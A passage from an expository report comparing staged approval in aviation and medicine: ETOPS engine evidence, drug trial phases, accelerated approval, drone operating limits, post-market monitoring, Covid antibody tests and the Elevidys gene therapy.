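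Boeing asked for the 777 to be allowed, from its first day in service, to fly routes up to 180 minutes from an airport at single-engine speed. The FAA agreed in 1994, through special conditions that set five requirements in place of a service record. Boeing had to design the engines to prevent shutdowns, where the ordinary rules required only that a shutdown should not endanger the flight. It had to show that it had removed the causes of past shutdowns, carry out extra tests, and have no more failures in those tests than aircraft already approved for 180 minutes would have. It also had to track and correct problems both before and after approval. The FAA did not consider any one of these requirements sufficient.

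The tests were long by industry standards. For each engine type, one engine ran on the ground through the equivalent of 3,000 flights, and a 777 fitted with that type then made 1,000 flights. Boeing also flew eight three-hour diversions on one engine. According to DeSantis, those 24 hours equalled all the diversion time the 767 had accumulated in its first five years of ETOPS. FAA officials spent 120,000 hours on the 777, about three times as many as on any other aircraft.

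The chairman of an airline passengers' association objected that "no amount of testing can take the place of real life". The FAA approved the first version, with Pratt & Whitney engines, on 30 May 1995. United Airlines began service in June but, to satisfy its pilots, kept to 120 minutes for the first few months.

Europe's Joint Aviation Authorities (JAA) refused to grant 180 minutes at the start. That spring, Norris reported in *Flight International* that the JAA would allow no more than 120. It wanted a further 20,000 hours in service for the Pratt & Whitney and Rolls-Royce engines, and 50,000 for General Electric's GE90. These terms suggest that the JAA thought tests could replace some service experience but not all of it, and that it wanted more from the GE90 because that was the only one of the three not based on an earlier engine.

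The European wait was too short to measure the shutdown rate. An engine at the ceiling of 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 hours would average 0.4 shutdowns in 20,000 hours, and would have none about 67% of the time. The wait could only have caught a very bad engine, such as one with ten times that rate, which would have had less than a 2% chance of finishing without a shutdown.

None of the three engine types had a shutdown in at least its first year of service. Their shutdown rates later peaked at 0.018 for Pratt & Whitney, 0.016 for Rolls-Royce and 0.021 for General Electric, whose engine exceeded the ceiling for one month, according to the FAA's review in the Federal Register (2003). The FAA also learned of significant design problems in each type after approving it.

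The European terms would probably not have caught the first of these problems. The Pratt & Whitney engine's first two shutdowns came in August and October 1996, and a rate of 0.018 implies that the fleet had flown about 111,000 engine hours in the previous year. The fleet had almost certainly passed 20,000 hours long before then. A test of the engine's design would also have missed the cause, because it involved plastic shipping caps that mechanics had left in oil lines during an upgrade.

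Many of the other early faults were visible in advance. When engineers took apart the engines from the 3,000-cycle tests, they found that parts that later caused shutdowns or diversions in service were already in poor condition. They classed these as minor deviations, and nobody had to investigate how the parts might get worse. The FAA now requires a complete inspection after the test and an analysis of anything abnormal. It also replaced the fixed 1,000 test flights, only 91 of which had lasted two hours or more, with long flights and diversions like those the aircraft would make in service.

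### A clean record that ended in May

Boeing planned to get early approval for a new generation of its smaller 737 in a similar way. It ran the 3,000-cycle engine test but left out the 1,000 flights, so the FAA asked for some experience in service. Boeing and the FAA settled on 15,000 engine hours instead of 250,000. The FAA noted that the aircraft was developed from a reliable earlier 737 and had performed well in tests.

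The fleet reached 15,000 hours in April 1998 without a shutdown. The first came on 9 May, before the FAA had finished its assessment, and five more followed by the end of July. The rate peaked at 0.085 per 1,000 hours, above the 0.05 allowed for 120 minutes. The six shutdowns had three causes.

The clean record was weak evidence of a low shutdown rate, because a fleet with a true rate of 0.085 shutdowns per 1,000 hours would still fly 15,000 hours without one about 28% of the time. The FAA approved the aircraft for 120 minutes roughly a year after it entered service, by which time it had flown more than 300,000 engine hours and its rate had fallen to 0.020.

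The Federal Register review sensibly concluded that failures during testing can show that a design is not ready, but a lack of failures cannot show that it is. It also identified a problem that the thresholds had not addressed. Airlines were putting new 737s into service so quickly that new faults appeared faster than Boeing and the engine maker could correct the known ones. The 777 fleet was small enough for engineers to keep up. A cautious stage may therefore need to limit the number of units in use, as well as what each one may do.

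### Trials before approval

Medical regulators put most of their stages before approval. In the United States, a company that wants to try a new drug on people sends the FDA its laboratory and animal results, and may begin 30 days later unless the agency objects. Federal rules describe three phases of human trials. Phase 1 tests for side effects and a tolerable dose, usually in 20 to 80 people. Phase 2 tests whether the drug seems to work, in up to several hundred patients. Phase 3 involves several hundred to several thousand patients and provides most of the evidence for approval.

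Each phase exposes more people to the drug than the last, and most drugs that fail are stopped in the earlier phases. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an industry group, analysed drug programmes from 2011 to 2020. About 52% of drugs moved from phase 1 to phase 2, 29% of those reached phase 3, and 58% of those led to an application, of which the FDA approved 91%. Of every 100 drugs that entered phase 1, only about 15 reached the large phase 3 trials and eight reached the market.

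Starting with a few people limits harm only if the results arrive before the next person is exposed. In March 2006, doctors in London gave an antibody called TGN1412 to six healthy volunteers, about ten minutes apart. The dose was 1/500 of one that had seemed safe in animals. The first volunteer began to react after about an hour, when the others had already received the drug. Within hours, all six were critically ill with multiple organ failure, though all survived. European guidance now recommends leaving enough time between the first participants to see how each one responds.

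Makers of medical devices can start with even fewer people. In 2013 the FDA issued guidance on early feasibility studies, which generally begin with fewer than ten patients and can include the first use of a device in a human. The manufacturer can alter the device between patients as it learns. Because the design isn't final, these studies provide little evidence of how often the final device will fail, but they can reveal problems that no laboratory test would, such as a surgeon being unable to put the implant where the engineers intended. Larger trials follow once the design is stable.

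Even phase 3 trials are too small to find rare harms, just as 1,000 test flights can miss a rare fault, so some evidence can come only from wider use.

### Air taxis that fly before they are certified

The FAA has begun something similar for electric aircraft. An executive order of June 2025 created a pilot programme in which state and local governments work with manufacturers and operators to fly real missions before the aircraft have type certificates. The government chose eight projects in March 2026, and they now span 28 states, according to Aviation International News' *The year in eVTOLs* (2026).

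The first flights were in July 2026, when two Beta Technologies aircraft relayed a genetically modified pig heart from Virginia to Baltimore. Both were electric aeroplanes that use a runway, so the flights did not test vertical take-off. In late August, an uncrewed cargo aircraft that takes off vertically flew demonstrations in Louisiana. Joby's air taxi later flew over Tampa to open Florida's project.

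Starting with cargo sensibly limits harm, although people on the ground still bear some risk. The rest of the programme is looser than ETOPS. The FAA has said it will use what the teams learn to write rules, which is useful, but a manufacturer cannot tell from this what result would earn it permission to do more. A successful delivery also does not replace any test a manufacturer needs for its type certificate. By 1 December 2026, the FAA had not certified any electric air taxi that takes off vertically, and nobody had bought a ticket to fly in one.

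### When the later stage never comes

The FDA created accelerated approval in 1992, under pressure from people with AIDS who could not wait for long trials. It lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease based on an early sign, such as a shrinking tumour, that the drug is reasonably likely to help. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to show that patients live longer or feel better. The FDA converts the approval to a regular one if the trial succeeds, and can withdraw it if the trial fails.

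Some patients have benefited greatly from staged approval. In 2001 the FDA gave accelerated approval to imatinib, a drug for a form of leukaemia. Later evidence confirmed that it keeps most patients alive for many years, so more people would have died if the FDA had waited longer to approve it.

The second stage has been much less reliable. In 2022 the health department's inspector general found that 278 applications had received accelerated approval since 1992. Confirmatory trials were incomplete for 104 of them. Of those 104, 35 had at least one trial past its original completion date, in one case by almost 12 years. From 2018 to 2021, the public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid spent more than $18 billion on drugs with overdue trials.

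Completed trials have also often failed to show that a drug helps patients. A 2024 study in *JAMA* by Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff covered 46 uses of cancer drugs that the FDA had approved through this route between 2013 and 2017. By mid-2023, only 20 had been shown to lengthen life or improve its quality. The FDA had nevertheless converted 29 to regular approval, in some cases because the drug delayed tumour growth. Companies had withdrawn ten, and seven were still unresolved.

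The problem extends beyond accelerated approval. Thomas Moore and Curt Furberg followed the 20 drugs that the FDA approved in 2008 through all its approval routes, reporting their results in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2014. Companies had made 85 commitments to study the drugs further after approval. By 2013 they had fulfilled 26, or 31%. Some of the rest may not have been due yet, and a long safety study can reasonably take more than five years, but doctors were meanwhile prescribing the drugs without the results of the unfinished studies.

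ETOPS and accelerated approval have the same four parts, but they give companies opposite incentives. An airline that wanted to fly 180 minutes from land had to produce the evidence first, and it gathered that evidence on its ordinary flights. A drug company with accelerated approval can already sell its product at full price. The confirmatory trial is a separate expense, and the company has more to lose from a bad result than to gain from a good one. Once doctors can prescribe the drug, patients also have less reason to join a trial in which they might receive a placebo.

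American doctors prescribed Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, for 12 years under an accelerated approval that the FDA granted in 2011. The confirmatory trial recruited about 1,700 women, roughly three-quarters of them outside the United States, and in 2019 it found no benefit. The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawal in 2020, but the manufacturer contested it, and the drug stayed on the market until April 2023, four years after the trial failed.

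Congress changed the law in December 2022. The FDA can now require a company to have its confirmatory trial under way before approval. The FDA must set the trial's conditions, which may include a target completion date, by the day it approves the drug. Companies must report progress every six months, and the FDA has a faster procedure for withdrawing approval. Under draft guidance from January 2025, a trial generally counts as under way only if it has begun to enrol patients.

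Starting the confirmatory trial early is probably the most useful of these changes. FDA cancer specialists reported in 2022 that drugs reached a final decision years sooner if the trial was already running when they were approved. Starting early also avoids much of the recruitment problem, because patients join before they can get the drug outside the trial.

Even after the reform, a drug without a completed trial stays on sale until the FDA acts, whereas an aircraft without enough engine hours stays at its current limit. The European Union's version, conditional marketing authorisation, lasts one year, and the company has to apply to renew it. An expiry date gives the company a reason to finish the trial, but regulators will be reluctant to enforce it because that could take a drug away from patients it is helping. An expiry date therefore works best if the trial is already recruiting when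 sales begin.

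## Setting operating limits

The ETOPS distances limited how long an aircraft would have to fly on one engine if the other failed, but they did not prevent engine failures. Other operating limits work in much the same way. The regulator does not know how often a new product will fail, so it reduces the harm from a failure by restricting where and how people may use the product, who may use it and for whom.

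### Why a limit can replace evidence

The harm to expect from an hour of use is roughly the product of three numbers:

expected harm = failure rate × exposure × severity

Exposure is the number of people at risk when the product fails, and severity is how badly the failure hurts each of them. Measuring the failure rate of a new product can take years, and reducing it can take longer, but a regulator can cut exposure and severity on the first day.

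*Third Party Risk Modelling and Assessment for Safe UAV Path Planning* (2021) estimates the risk drones pose to people on the ground by multiplying the chance of a crash, the number of people hit and the share of them who would die. The number hit depends on the size of the area the falling drone strikes and how many people live there.

Suppose that a drone crashes once in 10,000 flight hours, a rate that Oh, Yoon and Kim (2022), in *Risk Analysis of Unmanned Aerial System Operations in Urban Airspace*, found in earlier risk studies. Suppose also that it hits anyone within an area of 10 square metres, or 0.00001 square kilometres. That is a plausible size, since EASA's *Guidelines for the Assessment of the Critical Area of an Unmanned Aircraft* (2024) give 6.5 square metres for drones up to a metre across and 65 for those up to three metres. Over countryside with 50 people per square kilometre,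 the expected number of casualties per flight hour is:

1/10,000 × 0.00001 × 50 = 0.00000005, or 5 in 100 million

Over a town with 5,000 people per square kilometre, it is 100 times higher.

EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) sets a target of less than one death on the ground per million flight hours. If everyone the drone hit died, its death rate would be one-twentieth of the target over the countryside and five times the target over the town. The same calculation gives the reliability the drone needs in each place. The last column of the table below uses the 3/n rule for test records with no failures.

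| People per square kilometre | Highest crash rate that meets the target | Crash-free hours needed to show it |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 500 hours | 1,500 |
| 5,000 | 1 in 50,000 hours | 150,000 |

A small firm could fly 1,500 hours in a few months, but flying 150,000 hours would take a large fleet, which the firm is unlikely to have before it is allowed to operate.

EASA has turned this trade into a procedure. Each tenfold increase in population density raises the drone's ground risk by one class. For a slow drone up to a metre across, with a low risk of mid-air collision and no other precautions, the checks on its design depend on population density. Over land with fewer than 50 people per square kilometre, the national authority may accept the designer's own declaration that the design complies. Between 500 and 5,000, EASA has to verify the design. A three-metre drone flown over an area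 that dense needs a type certificate.

The calculation relies on an assumed crash rate, which may vary by location. One study that Oh and colleagues cite assumed a rate ten times higher in urban areas than in suburban ones. A limit that keeps drones out of cities may therefore reduce risk by more than the formula suggests, but if a firm moves into a city, its old crash rate may no longer apply. Similarly, EASA does not automatically count the record of drones in its most lightly regulated category as evidence for riskier flights.

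The formula also works best for harm that is sudden and local. EASA's method excludes slow harms such as toxic emissions, and it leaves damage to critical infrastructure to a separate assessment. Keeping a drone over fields protects people in the town because a drone that fails comes down near where it was flying. Restricting where a technology operates would do much less about a harm that could spread.

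### Where and when drones may fly

The FAA relied heavily on limits in part 107, its 2016 rules for commercial drones weighing up to 55 pounds. Pilots could fly only in daylight and had to keep the drone in sight (AIN, 2026). They also had to stay below 400 feet in most places and avoid flying over people not involved in the flight. In return, the FAA did not require manufacturers to certify the design.

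Operators who wanted to exceed these limits could apply for a waiver. In 2021 the FAA widened the rules to allow some flights over people, as the law firm Knobbe Martens notes, and flights at night with suitable lights. Flying out of sight still normally requires an individual waiver. *Beyond Line of Sight*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, accepts that the line-of-sight limit suited the low-risk flights the FAA had in mind in 2016. But after a disaster, the area to inspect may stretch for dozens of miles, and a pilot or a chain of observers has to watch the drone all the way.

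In August 2025 the FAA proposed part 108, rules for routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight. The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* describes drones weighing up to 1,320 pounds with their load, flying at or below 400 feet in areas the agency has approved. Manufacturers would follow industry standards instead of getting the usual airworthiness certificate. The rules would set five categories of population density, with tighter limits in denser areas, and nobody could fly over a concert or a crowded park. An operator with a simple permit could fly only in the three less crowded categories, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Flying in the other two would require an operating certificate, which the FAA would issue only after a fuller review.

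The FAA had not issued the final rule by 3 December 2026. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reported that it had been under White House review since 10 July and that the legal deadline was 7 December. An earlier deadline, set by executive order, passed on 1 February. DroneXL (2026) blamed the delay on a dispute over which aircraft must give way.

A pilot who can see the drone can steer it away from other aircraft. Without a pilot watching, the drone has to detect those aircraft itself, which is much easier if they broadcast their position. The FAA therefore proposed that crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position should yield to drones in some circumstances, though not near airports or over the most crowded areas. This would shift part of the burden of avoiding collisions from drones to the pilots of crewed aircraft, who gain nothing from the drones.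 The FAA reopened the question for public comment in January.

### Who may operate an air taxi

The FAA's 2024 rules for powered-lift aircraft, which closed the gap that had kept Joby's air taxi from carrying paying passengers, limit who may fly these aircraft and how. The rules took effect in January 2025 and last ten years, so that the FAA can learn from operations before it writes permanent ones.

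Anyone in command of a powered-lift aircraft needs a qualification for that model. The controls differ so much between designs that experience in one may not help in another. To get round the old experience requirements, the FAA let manufacturers' own test pilots and instructors qualify first and then train others. The operating rules are based on those for both helicopters and aeroplanes. For example, an air taxi may carry a helicopter's smaller energy reserve only if it can land vertically anywhere along its route.

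The FAA's *Advanced Air Mobility* page describes the updates to these rules as complete. That is true for now, but nearly two of the ten years have passed without a certified air taxi to learn from. It would have been better to start the ten-year period when the first one entered service.

### Which patients, which camera and for how long

The FDA can limit whom a device is for and what equipment it works with. IDx-DR, the software that screens for diabetic eye disease, is for adults with diabetes who have no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. According to Innolitics' copy of the FDA's summary, clinics may use it only with one model of camera, the Topcon NW400, so the company did not have to prove that the software could read images from every camera. The labelling also warns that the software does not check for glaucoma, which people with diabetes may be more likely to have, and that a patient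 who gets no result needs a new test or a referral.

The best of these limits, stated in the FDA's April 2018 announcement, is that clinics should not use the software on pregnant patients. They are the one group for whom the argument for approval clearly fails. The FDA had tolerated some missed cases because retinopathy usually progresses slowly, but it can progress very quickly during pregnancy.

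Regulators can also limit how long a device is used. In 2025 the FDA cleared a brain implant from Precision Neuroscience for up to 30 days of use. The implant is a thin film with 1,024 electrodes that lies on the surface of the brain, and surgeons can use it to record or stimulate brain activity. The company's larger aim is to let paralysed people control a computer, and an implant for that purpose would have to stay in for years.

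The 30-day limit matches a boundary in the international standard for testing the biological safety of devices, which puts longer contact with the body in a separate category that needs more evidence. An implant removed after a month has little time to break down or cause a slow reaction in the surrounding tissue. Such a limit only works if removing the device is acceptable. It would have been useless for the metal hips, which also failed slowly, because patients would have needed the operation they hoped to avoid after only 30 days.

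### Who may prescribe a drug

Some drugs are dangerous enough that the FDA restricts who may supply them. Thalidomide, for example, caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies around 1960, mostly outside the United States. In 1998 the FDA approved it for a complication of leprosy, on condition that only registered doctors and pharmacies could supply it. Women who could become pregnant had to take regular pregnancy tests, and no patient could receive more than four weeks' supply at a time.

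The drug was still as likely to harm an exposed fetus, and the harm was still as severe, so the case for approval depended entirely on keeping exposure close to zero. In 2007 Congress gave the FDA general power to attach such conditions to a drug.

The results depend on the patients as well as the rules. Isotretinoin, an acne drug that also causes birth defects, is used by many more young women. In 2006 the FDA replaced a looser scheme for the drug with a strict registry called iPLEDGE. In a 2011 paper in the *Journal of the American Academy of Dermatology*, Shin and colleagues compared the two schemes in a large California health system. They found 3.1 exposed pregnancies per 1,000 courses of treatment before the change and 2.7 after it, but with only 29 pregnancies in total, the difference could easily be chance. The stricter scheme mostly added more registration and testing, which do not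 prevent pregnancy.

### How far software may change

A limit on use assumes that the product stays the same, but software often changes. Requiring a new submission for each significant change, as the FDA did with IDx-DR, protects patients but discourages improvements.

Since December 2022, the law has allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. Under the FDA's guidance for AI devices, the plan should describe the planned changes, include a protocol for making and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. The manufacturer may then make those changes without applying again, as long as each one passes the tests in the plan. It must still submit other significant changes to the FDA.

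For instance, a maker of eye-screening software might plan to support a second camera. The plan could state the camera's minimum resolution, the number of patients in the test, who will grade their images and the minimum sensitivity needed to pass. The FDA would be agreeing to the means of compliance before the new version of the software exists.

A firm can pass such a test by luck if it tries often enough. If it retrains its software 20 times and none of the new versions is good enough, but each has an independent 5% chance of passing anyway, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. A sound plan therefore limits the number of attempts or requires new test data for each. It should also require the firm to compare every version with the one the FDA reviewed, because comparing each only with the previous one would allow the gradual drift that occurred in the chain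 of hip implants.

### What makes a limit work

A good operating limit addresses the hazard that nobody has ruled out yet. Other people can see when someone breaches it, and someone accountable enforces it.

Matching the limit to the hazard is hard because a failure may also disable the limit. When EASA assigns a drone's basic risk class, it uses the highest speed the drone can be commanded to reach, even if the operator promises to fly more slowly to reduce crash damage. A drone that is out of control may exceed the promised speed. Weight is more dependable because a failure doesn't make a drone heavier. A drone of 250 grams or less that cannot exceed 25 metres per second therefore gets the lowest class over any density of population, except over crowds.

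Breaches of operating limits are easiest to detect when the product reveals them. The FAA's *Drone Normalization Strategy Report* (2026) explains that most American drones must broadcast their identity and location. Under the proposed part 108, operators would also have to report each drone's flight hours and any malfunction that took it into an unauthorised area. By contrast, if a clinic uses IDx-DR on a pregnant patient, the only evidence may be a line in her medical record.

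A visible rule still needs enforcement. Recreational pilots must keep their drones in view, but in January 2025 a man flew one towards a wildfire in Los Angeles and lost sight of it after more than 2.5 kilometres. It hit a firefighting aircraft and made a hole in the wing, which put the aircraft out of action. He later pleaded guilty to a federal offence. Prosecution may deter other pilots, but it came too late to prevent this collision. Software that blocks a drone from entering closed airspace can stop a careless pilot beforehand. Days after the collision, DJI, the largest drone maker, replaced its automatic blocks in the United States with warnings that a pilot can dismiss. DJI argued that the operator is responsible, which is legally correct, but the change removed the one control that worked without anyone's cooperation.

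### Off-label use

In the United States, the most common way around the limits on a medical product is off-label use, which is legal. Doctors may prescribe an approved drug for a disease, dose or group of patients not on its label, and may use devices off-label too, because the FDA does not regulate the practice of medicine.

FAA rules require pilots to obey the operating limits in the aircraft's flight manual, and a pilot who ignores them can lose their licence. The FAA regulates both the manufacturer and the user, but the FDA mainly regulates the manufacturer, so doctors can treat many of its limits as advice.

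Off-label use is common. In the *Archives of Internal Medicine* in 2006, Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford estimated that it made up 21% of office-based doctors' use of 160 common drugs in 2001, and that about 73% of this off-label use had little or no scientific support. Some off-label use is still good medicine. Manufacturers have often not tested drugs in children, for example, so a doctor who stuck to the label would have little to offer them.

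In a 2016 study in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Eguale and colleagues compared adverse events from approved and off-label drug use among about 46,000 patients in Quebec. Patients had 12.5 adverse events per 10,000 person-months on drugs taken for an approved use, 13.2 for off-label uses with strong evidence, and 21.7 for off-label uses without it. The study was not a randomised trial, so sicker patients may account for part of the gap. Even so, the pattern suggests that the danger comes from the lack of evidence, and that the label is useful as a rough guide to which uses have strong evidence.

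A popular combination of diet drugs shows how far use can exceed an approved limit. The FDA had approved fenfluramine and phentermine separately, each for short-term use. That limit was sensible, but nobody was responsible for enforcing it. In the 1990s doctors began prescribing the drugs together for months at a time, and in 1996 American prescriptions for the two passed 18 million. In 1997 doctors reported unusual heart valve disease in 24 women who had taken the combination, and fenfluramine came off the market that September.

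### The pressure to widen

A limit keeps a firm out of part of its market, so the firm will usually try to widen the limit. It can do this honestly by producing more evidence, but encouraging people to ignore the limit is cheaper. American law generally forbids drug companies to promote off-label uses, but the profits from doing so can exceed the penalties. In 2009 Pfizer agreed to pay $2.3 billion to settle charges that included promoting Bextra, a painkiller, for uses and doses that the FDA had refused to approve because of safety concerns. This was the largest health fraud settlement up to that time and equaled about 17 days of Pfizer's revenue that year.

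Restricted distribution can fail under this pressure. From 2012 the FDA restricted the distribution of fast-acting fentanyl, which was meant for cancer patients already used to opioids and could stop anyone else's breathing. The programme checked that doctors had enrolled and signed a form confirming that they understood the rule, although the danger depended on which patients they treated. Rollman and colleagues reported in *JAMA* in 2019 that, according to insurance claims, between 35% and 55% of the patients who received these drugs were not used to opioids. One manufacturer, Insys, had bribed doctors to prescribe its version, and a jury convicted its founder that year.

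Drone companies have openly pressed for wider limits through waivers and rulemaking, often with good reason. According to the FAA's strategy report, approvals for routine flights beyond the operator's sight showed how such flights can work at scale. But approvals alone are weak evidence of safety. The useful figures are crashes per flight hour and the number of people underneath.

The industry already wants more than part 108 would allow. Officials quoted in Aviation Week's *BVLOS Rule Will Be Starting Point, Not Finish Line* treat the rule as only the beginning of commercial growth. *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM*, published on the trade site Autonomy Global, reports that the overwhelming majority of the operators it heard from would have to stop their current operations under the proposal. Those operators had an interest in making the proposal sound harsh, but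 their complaint is plausible because a firm builds its business around whatever its waiver permits. This also makes a waiver easier to grant than to take back. If each waiver required its holder to report flight hours and crashes, the FAA could use that data, as well as the operators' claims, to decide whether to widen the limit for everyone.

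## Monitoring in service, withdrawing approval and writing general rules

A regulator that approves a product on incomplete evidence has to get the rest from people who use it. It needs reports of failures, someone to investigate them, a measure of how much people use the product, and the power to restrict or stop use quickly.

A duty to report does little unless someone checks that people comply. Jesse Gelsinger, aged 18, died in a gene therapy trial in Philadelphia in 1999. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, then asked researchers using the same type of virus about serious adverse events. They sent in 691. NIH rules had already required them to report these events, but they had reported only 39.

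Drug companies must report serious and unexpected reactions to the FDA within 15 days of learning of them, and device makers normally have 30 days to report a death or serious injury. But companies often depend on doctors to tell them about these events, and American doctors generally have no duty to do so. In a 2006 review of 37 studies, published in *Drug Safety*, Hazell and Shakir found that a median of 94% of adverse drug reactions went unreported. At that rate, a company that received three reports would have missed about 47 other cases.

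Ten injuries could mean that a product is dangerous or just widely used, so the regulator also needs a measure of use, such as hours flown or patients treated. Airlines log every flight hour, but the FDA's database of adverse drug reactions doesn't include the number of people who took each drug.

The investigator should preferably not be the office that granted the approval. The NTSB investigates air accidents but certifies nothing, so it could blame the FAA for the 787's batteries without criticising its own work. American medicine has no equivalent, and the FDA mostly investigates products it approved itself.

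### Directives, recalls and label changes

The FAA's main tool is the airworthiness directive. The agency issues one when it finds an unsafe condition in a product and expects to find it in others of the same design. The directive tells owners what to inspect, repair or stop doing, and by when. Nobody may fly an aircraft that does not comply. The FAA normally asks for comments first, but it can skip this step in an emergency, as it did when it grounded the 787.

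A regulator that can withdraw approval still has to decide when to do so. The 737 MAX first crashed in October 2018, and nine days later the FAA issued an emergency directive that added instructions for pilots to the flight manual. That December, an FAA analysis estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let airlines keep flying the MAX while Boeing worked on the software, and grounded it only after the second crash. If the FAA had decided in advance what level of risk would lead it to stop flights, it would at least have had to explain why it was making an exception.

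Manufacturers usually decide whether to recall a medical product, and a recall may involve correcting a device where it is instead of taking it back. The FDA grades recalls by danger, from class I, where serious injury or death is reasonably likely, to class III, where harm is unlikely. It can order recalls of dangerous devices and biological products, but for most drugs it has to ask the manufacturer to recall them.

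The FDA can also require a company to change a drug's label. Once the FDA notifies the company of a new serious risk, the company has 30 days to propose new wording or argue that none is needed. If they still disagree after further talks, the FDA can order the change.

### Antibody tests that nobody had checked

In a public health emergency, the FDA can grant temporary permission called an emergency use authorisation. The developer only has to show that its product "may be effective" and that the likely benefits outweigh the risks.

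Even this lower standard caused delay early in the Covid-19 pandemic. The first authorised test for active infection came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but many laboratories could not use it for weeks, according to *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies* (2022), an audit by the federal health department's Office of Inspector General. No other test was authorised in the meantime.

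The FDA was therefore under pressure to move faster. On 16 March 2020 it concentrated its reviewers on tests for active infection and let firms sell antibody tests, which detect past infection, without authorisation. A firm had to validate its own test, notify the FDA and state in the test reports that the agency had not reviewed the test. The FDA expected researchers to be the main users and restricted the tests to laboratories certified for complex work.

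By the end of April, 164 commercial antibody tests were on the market. *Antibody (Serology) Tests for COVID-19* (West, Kobokovich and colleagues, 2021) describes sellers who had previously marketed scar lotion and "male enhancement powder". The city of Laredo, Texas, spent $500,000 on tests, mistakenly believing that they could diagnose active infections. The manufacturer advertised a specificity of 97%, but the real figure was close to 20%. Of 1,000 people who had never had the virus, such a test would tell about 800 that they had, rather than the 30 expected from the advertised figure. These false positives were dangerous because politicians were promoting antibody tests as a way to get people back to work.

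The policy had removed the FDA's check before sale and also much of its monitoring after sale. Developers of authorised tests had to report suspected false results, which gave the agency its best information about tests already on the market, but this condition did not apply to tests without authorisation.

On 4 May the FDA reversed the policy. It gave commercial manufacturers ten business days to apply for authorisation, and those that chose not to apply had to stop distributing their tests. The FDA also set minimums of 90% for sensitivity and 95% for specificity, measured on at least 30 positive and 75 negative samples. These samples are small, so a test that detects 27 of 30 positives has a measured sensitivity of 90% but a 95% confidence interval of about 73% to 98%.

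The National Cancer Institute began checking tests on its own set of blood samples. By early 2021 the FDA had found that two-thirds of the applications involving tests the institute evaluated lacked adequate performance data. The makers had not shown that these tests were accurate, although some may have been.

The FDA took far longer to remove COVID-19 antibody tests than to admit them. By 1 February 2021 it had removed 225 from its list, sent 15 warning letters and put 88 firms on import alert, according to the excerpts in Precision Vaccinations' *U.S. FDA’s Experience with COVID-19 Antibody Tests* (2021). West and colleagues criticised the lack of recalls for tests already sold.

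Jeffrey Shuren, the head of the FDA's device centre, and his colleague Timothy Stenzel called the March policy "flawed" in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in February 2021. They concluded that they "would not have permitted serology tests to be marketed without FDA review" (quoted in Oakes, 2021, *CDRH officials dissect early-pandemic test guidance missteps*). They also blamed the administration for promoting the tests and making insurers pay for uses that the science did not support. They wanted the government to be able to evaluate tests independently before the next outbreak.

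They were probably right about antibody tests, since few patients needed one urgently. Tests for active infection are harder to judge. From 29 February the FDA let qualified laboratories use their own tests before review, and it later found design or validation problems in 82 of 125 applications. But without that policy there would have been hardly any testing at the time. MedTech Dive reported that the GAO's main recommendation was a defined policy for waiving review in an emergency. Such a policy should keep the duty to report, which takes little time and matters most when nobody has checked the product.

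### Elevidys

With the antibody tests, the FDA waived its review. With Elevidys it carried out a full review, but its leadership overruled the reviewers.

Elevidys is a gene therapy from Sarepta Therapeutics for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited muscle-wasting disease that mostly affects boys. A virus carries a gene for a shortened version of the muscle protein that these patients lack. Patients receive a single infusion, which doctors cannot reverse, so a report of harm mainly helps those who have not yet been treated.

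| Date | Who could receive Elevidys in the United States | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Children aged 4 and 5 who could walk | FDA, by accelerated approval |
| June 2024 | Patients aged 4 and over, whether or not they could walk | FDA |
| 15 June 2025 | Only those who could walk | Sarepta, after a second death |
| 22 July 2025 | Nobody | Sarepta, at the FDA's request |
| 28 July 2025 | Those who could walk | Sarepta, on the FDA's recommendation |
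| 14 November 2025 | Those aged 4 and over who could walk | FDA, by changing the label |

Peter Marks, who then headed the FDA's centre for biological products, pushed through both approvals. FDA staff had objected to the first over manufacturing quality, safety and effectiveness, according to AJMC (2024). In October 2023 a trial in children aged 4 to 7 missed its main goal, and the reviewers concluded from this that the therapy had shown no clinical benefit. Marks overruled them again, citing the evidence as a whole (Citeline's *Déjà Vu*).

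In 2024 the FDA gave Elevidys accelerated approval for patients who could not walk, while the confirmatory trial was still under way, according to Pharma Manufacturing's *Sarepta wins label expansion for Duchenne therapy Elevidys*. Unlike the regulators who extended ETOPS, the FDA widened the permission before it had the confirming evidence. These patients also tend to be older and heavier, so they receive more of the virus, because the dose depends on body weight.

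Sarepta announced one death from acute liver failure in March 2025 and another in June. Neither patient could walk. The third patient to die was a 51-year-old man in a trial of a different Sarepta therapy that used the same virus. The press revealed his death on 17 July, and the company told investors the next day, according to Pharmaceutical Technology's *Sarepta halts Elevidys shipments following FDA pressure*.

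On 18 July the FDA asked Sarepta to stop all shipments of Elevidys, and the company refused. It agreed three days later, and the pause took effect on 22 July. The FDA could have suspended the product's licence instead, but Sarepta could then have demanded a hearing. The request was quicker, but it depended on Sarepta's agreement.

In November, the FDA (2025) removed patients who cannot walk from the approved use. It also added a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, about liver failure. Patients must now stay near a suitable hospital for at least two months after the infusion. Sarepta must also follow 200 patients for at least a year. If none of them suffers liver failure, the true rate could still be about 1.5%, by the 3/n rule. Whether parents should accept such a risk depends on how much the therapy helps, which is still uncertain after the failed trial.

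Neither the July nor the November announcement gave the number of patients who had received Elevidys, so a parent could learn how many had died but could not work out the risk.

Sarepta hopes to offer the therapy again to patients who cannot walk, together with sirolimus, a drug that suppresses the immune system. It is testing the combination in about 25 of these patients and expects 12-week results in early 2027 (Sarepta, 2026). Even if all 25 survive, the true death rate could be as high as 11%. The researchers can learn more from milder liver injuries, which are more common than deaths, much as the FAA learned more from shutdowns of one engine than from shutdowns of both.

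### From one eye-screening device to the next

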